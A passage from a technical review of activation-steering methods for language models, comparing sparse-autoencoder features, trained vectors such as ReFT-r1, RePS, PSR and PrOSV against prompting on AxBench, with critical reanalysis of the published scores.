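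Newer methods have closed much of the gap with prompting on the old tasks. RePS, a 2025 method for training steering directions, averages 0.720. It scores 0.756 at layer 10 of the 2B model, ahead of prompting's 0.698, but only 0.624 at layer 31 of the 9B model, where prompting scores 1.072. The original table shows the same pattern, with trained directions doing well on the small model and falling behind on the large one.

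HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, has the highest average on the leaderboard at 0.917, compared with 0.894 for prompting. These averages cover different tasks. HyperSteer has results only for layer 20 of each model, scoring 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B model. Prompting averages 0.903 on the same two tasks, which reduces HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to 0.014, close to a tie. HyperSteer is still the only internal method on the leaderboard that roughly matches prompting on the 9B model.

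A version of the SAE method that filters out unsuitable features averages 0.508 on the two 9B tasks, while plain SAEs average 0.166. Both use the same kind of dictionary, so the low score for plain SAEs doesn't by itself show that their directions are useless for steering.

### The conclusions and the caveat about labels

Wu and colleagues concluded that well-crafted prompts steered models most reliably, with finetuning close behind, and that internal methods had not yet matched either. SAEs were uncompetitive at both steering and detection. They regarded ReFT-r1 as the most promising internal method because it was competitive on both tasks and, unlike a prompt, gave researchers a direction to inspect.

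Wu and colleagues proposed learning dictionaries from labeled concepts as an alternative to SAEs. They released two such dictionaries, one made with ReFT-r1 and one with DiffMean, along with training data for 16,000 concepts. Users can add a direction for a new concept without retraining the rest, but they must know the concept in advance. Wu and colleagues accepted that the two approaches could complement each other, since an SAE can help find concepts that nobody has listed.

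Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the paper, restates its central argument in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes on a song he had written about the dispute. He says that SAEs weren't competitive at this kind of steering and that no internal method beat prompting at the basic version of the task. He objects that Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration included no strong baseline such as a simple prompt. He also thinks that researchers later overreacted against SAEs, as if someone had learned that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves and decided that carpentry was useless.

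Potts also objects to the cost of SAEs. He estimates that the computation to train the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, excluding the cost of running the models or storing their activations. He argues that thousands or millions of small supervised models would often be cheaper than one large SAE. That is true for an operator who wants a few concepts, since AxBench's examples cost less than a cent per concept. But his estimate also comes to about a cent per feature, because Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features. Many of those features overlap or have no use for steering, but anyone can download them for free.

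Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs performed poorly at least partly because Neuronpedia's automatic labels often miss more abstract ideas. Potts similarly points out that a language model writes the description of each feature, and that an SAE's accuracy in reconstructing activations doesn't ensure the description is right. Wu and colleagues left open whether SAEs would do better with more accurate and less superficial labels.

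## Choosing features by their effect on the output, 2025

AxBench relied on automatic labels to match SAE features to concepts. Four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that these labels are a poor way to choose features for steering, and proposed a quick test of what a feature makes the model write. They reported that SAEs scored two to three times higher on AxBench after they dropped the features that failed the test.

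### Input features and output features

The test uses the logit lens, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Arad and colleagues apply it to the feature's decoder direction $d_f$ instead,

$$\ell(d_f) = W_U^\top\,\mathrm{LN}(d_f),$$

where LN is the rescaling that the model performs before its final step and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the result into token scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's list, $L_f$. If someone added the decoder direction at a middle layer and it reached the end of the model unchanged, these are the tokens it would promote. Later layers also react to the addition, so the list is only a prediction.

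The input score measures how well the list matches the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 passages from Neuronpedia in which the feature is strongly active, and find the token in each passage where its value is highest. With $T$ for those tokens,

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_f\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether turning the feature up makes the model favor the tokens on the list.

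1. Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Repeat this with the feature's value raised by 10 times the largest value that any feature reached on the opening.
3. In each run, find the listed token that the model ranks highest, and note its rank $r$ and probability $p$.
4. Weight the probability by the rank, with $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, and subtract the unsteered result from the steered one:

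$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The rank hardly affects the score in practice. A token with a probability of 0.1 can't rank below tenth, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1. An output score of 0.1 therefore means that the amplified feature raised the best listed token's probability to roughly 10 percent or more. Computing the score took about six seconds per feature on one GPU and needed no examples of the concept.

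Arad and colleagues call a feature with a high input score an input feature and one with a high output score an output feature. Their example of an input feature, from layer 8, has a list of variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.822, so in about 82 percent of the passages the most strongly activating token was on the list. Its output score is 0.000005. When they steered with it after the opening "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher at medium strength. At high strength it wrote "school" over and over, with an occasional "education" or "primary". The later layers seem to have treated the current word as if it were "primary" and predicted what usually follows.

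The output feature is from layer 22, and its list consists of variants of "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.808. At its best strength, the model continued the same opening with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At high strength, it just repeated "hair". The output score doesn't measure coherence, so a high score only suggests that some lower strength might produce a readable sentence containing the word.

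### Where each kind sits in the network

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Both scores were low in the layers between, where features may do intermediate work that isn't closely tied to particular words. The logit lens is less reliable far from the final layer, so the scores may miss real effects in earlier layers, although many features had coherent token lists even in the earliest ones.

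Few features had both a high input score and a high output score, and those that did often steered toward a neighboring word. The list for one such feature began with "contact", and the feature had an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Turning it up made Gemma-2-2B write repeatedly about "lenses", which was much further down the list. This counts as a success under the output score, but a judge looking for "contact" might disagree.

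This division could help explain why AxBench's SAE-A steered no better than plain SAEs, since choosing the feature that best detects a concept may favor input features.

To test whether the output score predicts steering success, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 short openings and counted the listed tokens in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 with all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only those whose output score was at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped when they used only features from later layers, so its benefit doesn't come only from picking the right layers. But the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens, so we would expect them to be closely related. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks the text for the concept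 the label describes and isn't given the list.

### The AxBench scores, with and without the filter

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with the 500 features that the benchmark assigns to each of layers 20 and 31. They averaged the scores of the features that passed various thresholds.

| SAE features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
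| All, as rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The claimed improvement compares the last row with the first, where the score rises by a factor of 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. But the second row, before any filtering, is already well above the first. Filtering multiplies the second row's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain came from rerunning the test under different conditions.

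The filter's larger effect at layer 20 fits how output scores vary across layers. Layer 20 is just under halfway through the model's 42 layers, where output scores are usually low and many features should steer poorly. By layer 31, more features should be output features, so the filter should have fewer to remove.

Arad and colleagues compared these results with Wu and colleagues' published scores for other methods. At layer 31, the filtered features scored 0.470, higher than the 0.401 of ReFT-r1, AxBench's trained steering direction. At layer 20, they scored lower than ReFT-r1's 0.630. Arad and colleagues reported the layer 20 score as 90.7 percent of the best representation-based method's score, but that figure matches a comparison with the 0.602 scored by LoRA, a finetuning method. The features reached 86.7 percent of ReFT-r1's score. LoReFT, a finetuning method that trains small edits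 to the activations, scored 0.777 and 0.764 at the two layers, and prompting scored about 1.07 at both.

In their May 2025 preprint, Arad and colleagues described the filtered SAEs as "competitive with supervised methods". They strengthened this to "matching the performance of existing supervised methods" in the abstract of the November conference version. Averaged over the two layers, the filtered SAEs score 0.508, which roughly matches ReFT-r1 at 0.516 but not LoRA at 0.591. The comparison with ReFT-r1 assumes that both scores come from the same test.

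### What changed in the rerun

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions and because a language model's grades can be unstable. Their procedure differs from AxBench's in several other ways.

- **Order of averaging.** Arad and colleagues average the concept, instruct and fluency scores over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, the reverse of AxBench's order.
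- **Judge.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers instead of GPT-4o-mini.
- **Instructions.** Arad and colleagues matched the instructions to the type of concept, using general requests for text, school mathematics problems for mathematics, and Alpaca-Eval for code. AxBench uses Alpaca-Eval for every concept. It is probably easier to work a mathematical concept into the answer to a mathematics problem than into a history of Walt Disney.
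- **Steering strength.** They tried 14 factors from 0.4 to 100, scaled differently from AxBench's. They appear to have chosen the best one by counting listed tokens and measuring how predictable the text was, where AxBench uses the judge's overall score.
- **Reconstruction error.** Like Bhalla and colleagues, they didn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back, which should lower their scores.

The order of averaging can explain a large increase by itself. Suppose one answer in five scores 2 on everything, while the other four are fluent and relevant but ignore the concept. AxBench gives the first answer 2 and the others 0, for an average of 0.4. Averaging first gives 0.4 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, and their harmonic mean is

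$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.4} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}} = 0.857.$$

The score for the same five answers more than doubles. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it doesn't help a method whose answers all score 2. So it helps inconsistent methods most, and makes SAEs look closer to prompting than they would under AxBench's rule.

Other reruns support AxBench's lower figure. Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B with 100 randomly chosen Neuronpedia features, took the harmonic mean for each answer separately, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. A group that trained its own SAEs for layer 20 of the same model got 0.142 without filtering. The higher starting point is more likely to come from the changed procedure than from an error in AxBench. The published scores for DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and prompting come from the original procedure and might also rise under the new one.

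### The concepts that the filter removes

AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average. The other methods' published scores still cover all 500 concepts at each layer, including those with no useful SAE feature.

Arad and colleagues don't report how many AxBench concepts passed each threshold, only that a threshold of 0.01 removes about 60 percent of the features they sampled at random from all layers. A threshold of 0.1 must remove more. If few concepts remained at layer 20, the score of 0.546 could be quite uncertain. The scores at that layer also don't rise steadily with the threshold, since raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.338.

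With $q$ for the share of concepts that pass, the average over the full set is

$$m_{\text{all}} = q\,m_{\text{pass}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{fail}}.$$

Suppose 100 of the 500 concepts at layer 20 passed the highest threshold. They average 0.546 and the full set averages 0.293, so the other 400 must average about 0.230. The filter selects the better features but doesn't improve any answer. If an operator had to steer toward all 500 concepts and counted each dropped one as a zero, the average would be 0.109.

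The surviving concepts may also be easier for every method. A feature with a high output score promotes particular tokens, so its concept is more likely to be a simple word such as "hair", which a prompt or a DiffMean vector could also steer toward. A fair comparison would test every method on the surviving concepts with the same instructions, judge and scoring rule. The filtered SAEs might still do well, but we can't tell from the published figures.

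AxBench and the filtered test measure success at different tasks. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a method steers toward it. This is the relevant test for an operator who wants answers to mention baseball, or a developer who wants to reduce a particular harmful behavior. They can't switch to another concept, such as hair, just because the SAE has a better feature for it. Prompting and DiffMean can be applied to any concept that someone can describe or illustrate. An SAE can fail because it has no feature for the concept, because the label points to the wrong feature, or because the feature detects the concept without promoting it in the output.

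The output score can still help on this task. An operator can use it to identify a feature that probably won't work before paying to generate and grade answers, and use a prompt instead. The score can also help choose between several features with plausible labels for the same concept. That would improve the result without dropping any concepts, but the AxBench experiment didn't test it because the benchmark had already assigned the features.

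The filtered test comes closer to starting with an SAE and finding the concepts it can steer toward, which matters to someone exploring a model without a list of concepts in mind. A researcher who wants to know whether SAE directions have any causal role needs only a good set of working features, even if many others fail. At six seconds per feature, scoring a 16,000-feature SAE would take about 27 hours on one GPU. If a tenth of the features passed, the researcher would have 1,600 candidate features for steering but would still need to check what each one does.

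The encouraging results of Arad and colleagues on this task suggest that not every feature steers as poorly as the low average for plain SAEs. But they don't overturn AxBench's finding about steering toward a concept chosen in advance.

### Whether more interpretable autoencoders steer better

A more interpretable SAE needn't be better for steering if a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token, and each had about 16,000 features.

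Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by giving a language model an automatically generated description of a feature and calculating the share of new passages for which the model correctly predicted whether the feature would be active. To test steering, they sampled 100 described features from each SAE and followed AxBench's procedure with six steering factors.

The rankings of the SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall rank coefficient of 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This coefficient is the share of SAE pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no association. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of the pairs.

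The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.543. It was slightly negative among SAEs with about 520 or 820 active features per token, but each level had only 15 SAEs, so those results are consistent with no association. The average across the six sparsity levels was 0.165, with an interval that includes zero. Some of the overall association may therefore arise because sparsity affects both interpretability and steering.

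Inaccurate feature descriptions could also contribute to the correlation. The same description is used to predict a feature's activations and to judge whether the steered text contains the concept, so a bad one can lower both scores. Each data point is also an average over many features in one SAE, so the result doesn't show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE will steer better.

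Wang and colleagues then tested the output score against an unfiltered baseline from the same experiment.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by output score multiplied the average by 1.7 to 1.8. This result is better evidence for the filter than the headline comparison by Arad and colleagues, because the procedure stayed the same and the test included a non-Gemma model. But it has the same selection problem, since the filtered averages cover fewer concepts. In a later test, Jørgensen and Hansen found only a "rather modest" improvement when they added an output-score threshold of 0.001 to their own feature-selection method.

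The last row of the table uses a new measure. For the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, Wang and colleagues calculate

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without the feature amplified, and favor features that change $C_k$ most in either direction. The measure ignores which tokens become more likely and whether they have anything to do with the concept. If it works anyway, much of the benefit of filtering may come from removing features that barely affect the output.

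Its advantage over the output score is less certain than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues ranked the features, divided them into tiers, measured how well different subsets steered, and kept the best subset for each SAE. Keeping the best-scoring of several subsets raises the result even when the subsets differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 percent over the output score, but the averages in the table work out to an improvement of about 30 percent. The larger figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs, which gives a lot of weight to those that started with very low scores.

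After this selection, the association with interpretability disappeared. In the preprint, the coefficient was −0.069, with an interval that includes zero. That coefficient relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage gain from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so it doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the selected features steer. In the 2026 conference version, Wang and colleagues say they compared interpretability with the steering score after selection, and they again report a coefficient of about zero. They also specify that "utility" means only steering as AxBench measures it, so an interpretable SAE may still be the better choice for studying what a model represents.

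## Vectors trained to steer, and vectors cleaned with autoencoders, 2024 to 2026

Filtering SAE features by their effects leaves the directions themselves unchanged. Other researchers tried to build better directions, either by training a vector on examples of the output they wanted or by using an SAE to choose or correct a vector. By 2026, the best of the trained interventions matched or beat prompting on some of AxBench's tasks, but vectors of this kind could also ruin a model's arithmetic, which AxBench doesn't test.

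### ReFT-r1: one vector to detect and to steer

Researchers can train a vector specifically to make a model write about a concept, whereas the DiffMean calculation doesn't include a test for that effect. They take responses that contain the concept, add a vector to the model's activations as it processes them, and adjust the vector by gradient descent to make the responses more probable. The model's weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues tested this method in AxBench as the "supervised steering vector". Its average steering score was 0.026, the lowest of any method they tried.

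Their own method, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), trains the same vector to detect the concept as well. For a vector $w$ of length 1, the detection value at token $i$ is

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i^\top w).$$

During training, the method averages the $k$ largest detection values in the text and adds that multiple of the vector at every token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \bar a\, w, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top }k} a_i .$$

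If a text of five tokens has detection values of 6, 4, 1, 0 and 0, and $k$ is 2, every token gets $5w$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p\left(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x\right) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top }k} a_i ,$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the response, and the model computes the probabilities with the vector added. The first term falls as the response becomes more probable. The second penalizes detection values outside the top $k$, which here means the single 1. Together they favor a vector that responds strongly to a few tokens and, when added, makes the model more likely to write the response. Nobody has to label individual tokens.

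To steer, Wu and colleagues add the vector at a constant strength, which they choose for each concept as they do for DiffMean. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as DiffMean (an AUROC of 0.938 against 0.942) and steered more than twice as well.

The improvement in steering probably didn't come from the detection task. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a constant vector only to raise the probability of the responses. At layer 20, it scored 0.504 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.633 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. Training on probability alone can therefore work, so the supervised steering vector must have failed for some other reason, such as the strength at which it was trained.

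### RePS: training on preferred responses

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, May 2025), partly by the same researchers, changed both the strength used in training and the objective. Earlier methods trained a vector at one strength and varied the strength only when steering. The new procedure picks a random strength from a fixed set during training, so the vector has to work at all of them. With this change and a new search for training settings, a vector trained only on response probability averaged 0.650 on AxBench's four tasks, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1.

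The new objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares two responses to the same instruction, one that contains the concept ($y^c$) and one that doesn't ($y$). An earlier method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), also trained on such pairs, but it measured each response's probability relative to its probability under the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this keeps the steered model too close to its usual behavior. An unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so a method that has to produce such answers must let the model depart far from that behavior. BiPO vectors averaged only 0.192 on the same four tasks.

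RePS trains in two directions. In one, it adds the vector and favors the response with the concept. In the other, it removes whatever the activation already contains along the vector,

$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h^\top w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w ,$$

and favors the ordinary response. With $p_+$ for probabilities when the vector is added and $p_0$ for probabilities when its direction is removed, the two comparisons are

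$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_+(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_+(y \mid x),$$

$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y|}\log p_0(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p_0(y^c \mid x),$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ keeps longer responses from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

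The weight $\beta^+$ is the unsteered model's log-probability for the ordinary response minus its log-probability for the response with the concept, or 1, whichever is larger. The weight $\beta^-$ is calculated the same way, with the subtraction reversed. RePS is "reference-free" only in that it doesn't penalize departures from the unsteered model, since it still uses that model to set the weights.

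Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary response a log-probability of −50 and the baseball response −80. Then $\beta^+$ is 30 and $\beta^-$ is 1. In the steering half of the loss, raising the baseball response's average log-probability per token counts 30 times as much as lowering the ordinary response's by the same amount. With weights like these, that half is close to training on response probability alone, which may be why RePS improved the average only from 0.650 to 0.720. Wu, Yu and colleagues say the reason for the improvement needs further study.

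They used RePS to train three kinds of intervention. The simplest is a steering vector added at one layer. The other two, LoRA and LoReFT, each act at four layers, and LoReFT edits only the activations of prompt tokens. The table gives the overall AxBench score for each intervention.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
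|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

At least two of the three interventions beat prompting at each layer of the 2B model, but prompting won every comparison on the larger models. The Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma 2, and the ratio to prompting is more informative. Vectors kept improving on larger models, but the RePS vector's score relative to prompting's did not rise. It was 83 percent at layer 20 of the 9B model, 83 percent on the 12B model and 82 percent on the 27B model.

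LoRA and LoReFT, the most flexible interventions, both fell behind the single vector on the Gemma 3 models, and LoReFT nearly failed on the largest one. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a longer search for training settings might have helped. The new objective also mattered less on these models, where a vector trained on response probability alone scored close to RePS, at 1.219 and 1.228.

### Keeping a concept out

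Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether their trained vectors could make a model avoid a concept. They rewrote the test instructions to draw out the concept, then steered with the vectors at negative strengths. They reversed AxBench's concept score, so that a complete absence of the concept earned 2, and kept the other two scores. As the prompting baseline, they used a system prompt to tell the model to avoid the concept.

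Prompting scored higher than the RePS vectors on every model, with scores between 1.26 and 1.45 compared with 0.83 to 1.21 for the vectors. The gap was widest at layer 31 of the 9B model, where prompting scored 1.431 and the vectors scored 0.834. On the 27B model, the gap was only 0.23.

RePS trains vectors both to produce a concept and to remove it. On Gemma 2, vectors trained only to produce the concept suppressed it slightly better than RePS vectors at all four layers. On the Gemma 3 models, RePS vectors scored about 0.1 higher.

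When users tried to override the operator's instruction, trained vectors generally remained more effective than prompts, at least at the better of the layers tested. Prompts also became less reliable on larger models, which Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute to those models' greater skill at following instructions, including a user's instruction to ignore the operator's.

### Choosing a vector by its effect on SAE features

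Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used an SAE to measure how a steering vector changes a model's writing. They found that amplifying a feature can produce something other than what the feature detects. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years. Another feature activates on "say", and steering with it made the model write "hello".

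To measure a vector's effect, they generate many short texts with the vector added and many without it. They run both sets through the unsteered model, encode the activations at layer 12 with an SAE of 16,384 features, and average each feature's value over each set. They then subtract the unsteered averages from the steered ones to get $y$, a list of the change in each feature's average.

Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, works backwards from a desired change to a vector.

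1. Measure the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE for the same layer. Scale each one so that it raises the model's prediction loss by 0.5, which makes them about equally disruptive.
2. Fit a linear formula, $\hat y = xM + b$, that predicts the effects of any vector $x$ of length 1. Each column $M_j$ of the matrix concerns one feature.
3. To target feature $j$, calculate

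$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert},$$

and rescale $s$ to length 1.

Among vectors of a given length, the one that points along $M_j$ has the largest predicted effect on the target feature. The list $b$ holds the changes that the formula predicts for a vector in any direction, and the second term pushes against them.

Chalnev and colleagues argue that the scaling in the first step indirectly penalizes effects on other features, which the formula doesn't do explicitly. A vector that disrupts many features reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on the target is small. They also tried the pseudoinverse of $M$, the standard way to solve for a vector with exactly the desired effects. It averaged 0.120 in their tests, a third of the simpler formula's score.

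Those tests used nine topics and the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which continued the words "I think" for 32 tokens. GPT-4o-mini graded how well each text matched the topic and how coherent it was, and the product of the two grades gave a score from 0 to 1. The baselines were a difference-in-means vector and the decoder direction of a matching SAE feature. Each method's score is its highest across the steering strengths tested.

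| Model | SAE-Targeted Steering | Difference in means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.360 | 0.217 | 0.129 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.338 | 0.253 | 0.218 |

On the smaller model, a good part of the targeted vector's lead comes from one topic, London, where it scored 0.538 and the baselines scored 0.048 and 0.006. Without London, its lead over difference-in-means falls from 0.144 to 0.100. On the larger model, the targeted vector beat difference-in-means on only four of the nine topics, but by larger margins than it lost by on the others.

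The coherence grades for the method may also be slightly too high. With targeted vectors, moderate steering made the text seem more coherent than unsteered text, and Chalnev and colleagues traced this to the second term of the formula. That term also filled the text with proper nouns, which they suspect the judge may have mistaken for better writing. The experiment had no prompting baseline because the base models were not trained to follow instructions.

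### Cleaning a vector with an SAE

A DiffMean vector picks up every consistent difference between its two sets of texts, including those unrelated to the concept. One possible remedy is to decompose the vector with an SAE and delete the irrelevant features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) cites an experiment on GPT-2 XL in which deleting features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering, but it warns that direct decomposition can mislead. One difficulty is that SAE feature values can't be negative, even though a difference between two averages can be negative along a feature's direction.

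Zhao and colleagues avoid this by applying the SAE to the activations of each text before averaging. They score each feature by how well it separates the two sets,

$$s_j = \frac{\left|\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\right|}{\sigma_{j,+}^2 + \sigma_{j,-}^2},$$

where the bars mark averages and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances within each set. They multiply the values of the $k$ best features by $m$, leave the other features alone, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. Then they compute a mean difference or train a probe from the modified activations.

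Although Zhao and colleagues call this denoising, it doesn't remove anything. With $K$ for the chosen features, the algebra of clamping shows that the new mean difference is

$$w' = w + (m-1)\sum_{j \in K}\left(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\right)d_j ,$$

which is the old vector plus a weighted sum of decoder directions. Suppose the old vector contains 3 units of the concept and 4 units of irrelevant style. If the chosen features capture 2 of the concept units and $m$ is 10, the method adds $9 \times 2 = 18$ units of concept. The ratio of concept to style goes from 3:4 to 21:4, so the style matters much less at any given strength.

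The method depends on selecting the right features. If the two sets differ consistently in style, as AxBench's do, it may select and amplify a style feature.

A revised version of the paper tests six behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each. Its results differ somewhat from the first version's. The table shows how much steering raised the share of answers that displayed the behavior, in percentage points.

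| Behavior | Probe | Probe with SAE | Mean difference | Mean difference with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | 9.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

The SAE step helped in all 12 comparisons. Relevance to the topic barely changed on average, though Zhao and colleagues rated it only for answers that showed the behavior. The cleaned probe did only about as well as the plain mean difference, which needs no SAE.

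The gains are consistent, but some may be due to chance. With 50 prompts, each answer is worth two points, so the improvement in corrigibility from 28 to 30 comes from one answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of $k$ and five of $m$, settings that the plain vectors don't have. If they picked the best combination on the same 50 prompts, some of the gain is luck. However, steering usually got worse when they amplified features outside the top $k$, which supports their explanation.

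A hybrid method also showed modest gains from sparse features. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimizes sparse features of the queries that attention uses to gather information. It steers toward the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning tasks from remembering to creating. Under AxBench's scoring rules, the method came first on five levels. On "understand", it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for similar optimization without sparse features and 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. On "evaluate", it led the version without sparse features by only 0.010. These scores aren't comparable with those on AxBench's leaderboard, because AxBench uses different concepts.

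### The 2026 methods that caught up with prompting

Two papers from May 2026 borrowed from the way prompts work. Heyman and Vandeputte had found that a steering prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) imitates this by calculating a separate strength for each token from its activation,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h^\top v + c)\,w ,$$

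where training sets $v$, $c$ and $w$, and the operator sets $\alpha$. One version of the training makes the model's activations match those it has under a steering prompt. The operator can then discard the prompt.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), which is applied only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Later tokens can attend to these, so the effect spreads through the answer much as an instruction's does. The method learns the vector's strength and direction together, so there is no need to search for a strength for each concept afterwards.

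| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | not tested | 0.905 |
| PSR, one layer | not tested | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| PSR, every layer | not tested | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The PSR rows show the version trained to match activations. At every layer, it beat prompting on both models. It did so by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its responses were noticeably less relevant to the request. PSR may be able to beat the prompting it imitates because it learns from responses written to include the concept, while a prompted Gemma sometimes leaves the concept out.

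Using a separate strength for each token didn't always help. At one layer of the 9B model, a constant vector trained to match the same activations scored 0.903, practically the same as PSR. PSR also has trouble with some formatting instructions. On a set of these, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7 percent of the time when prompted and 71.9 percent with the best PSR intervention. Combining a prompt with single-layer PSR reached 93.1 percent.

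PrOSV beat prompting on the 2B model but not on the 9B model. On Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 1.102 against 1.060 for prompting. That test covered only 100 concepts, so the small lead is uncertain.

Bao and colleagues also found a serious side effect that AxBench does not detect. They steered models toward 50 concepts while the models worked through tinyGSM8K, a short set of arithmetic word problems, and measured the share of correct answers.

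| Steering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| PrOSV | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Vector at every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |

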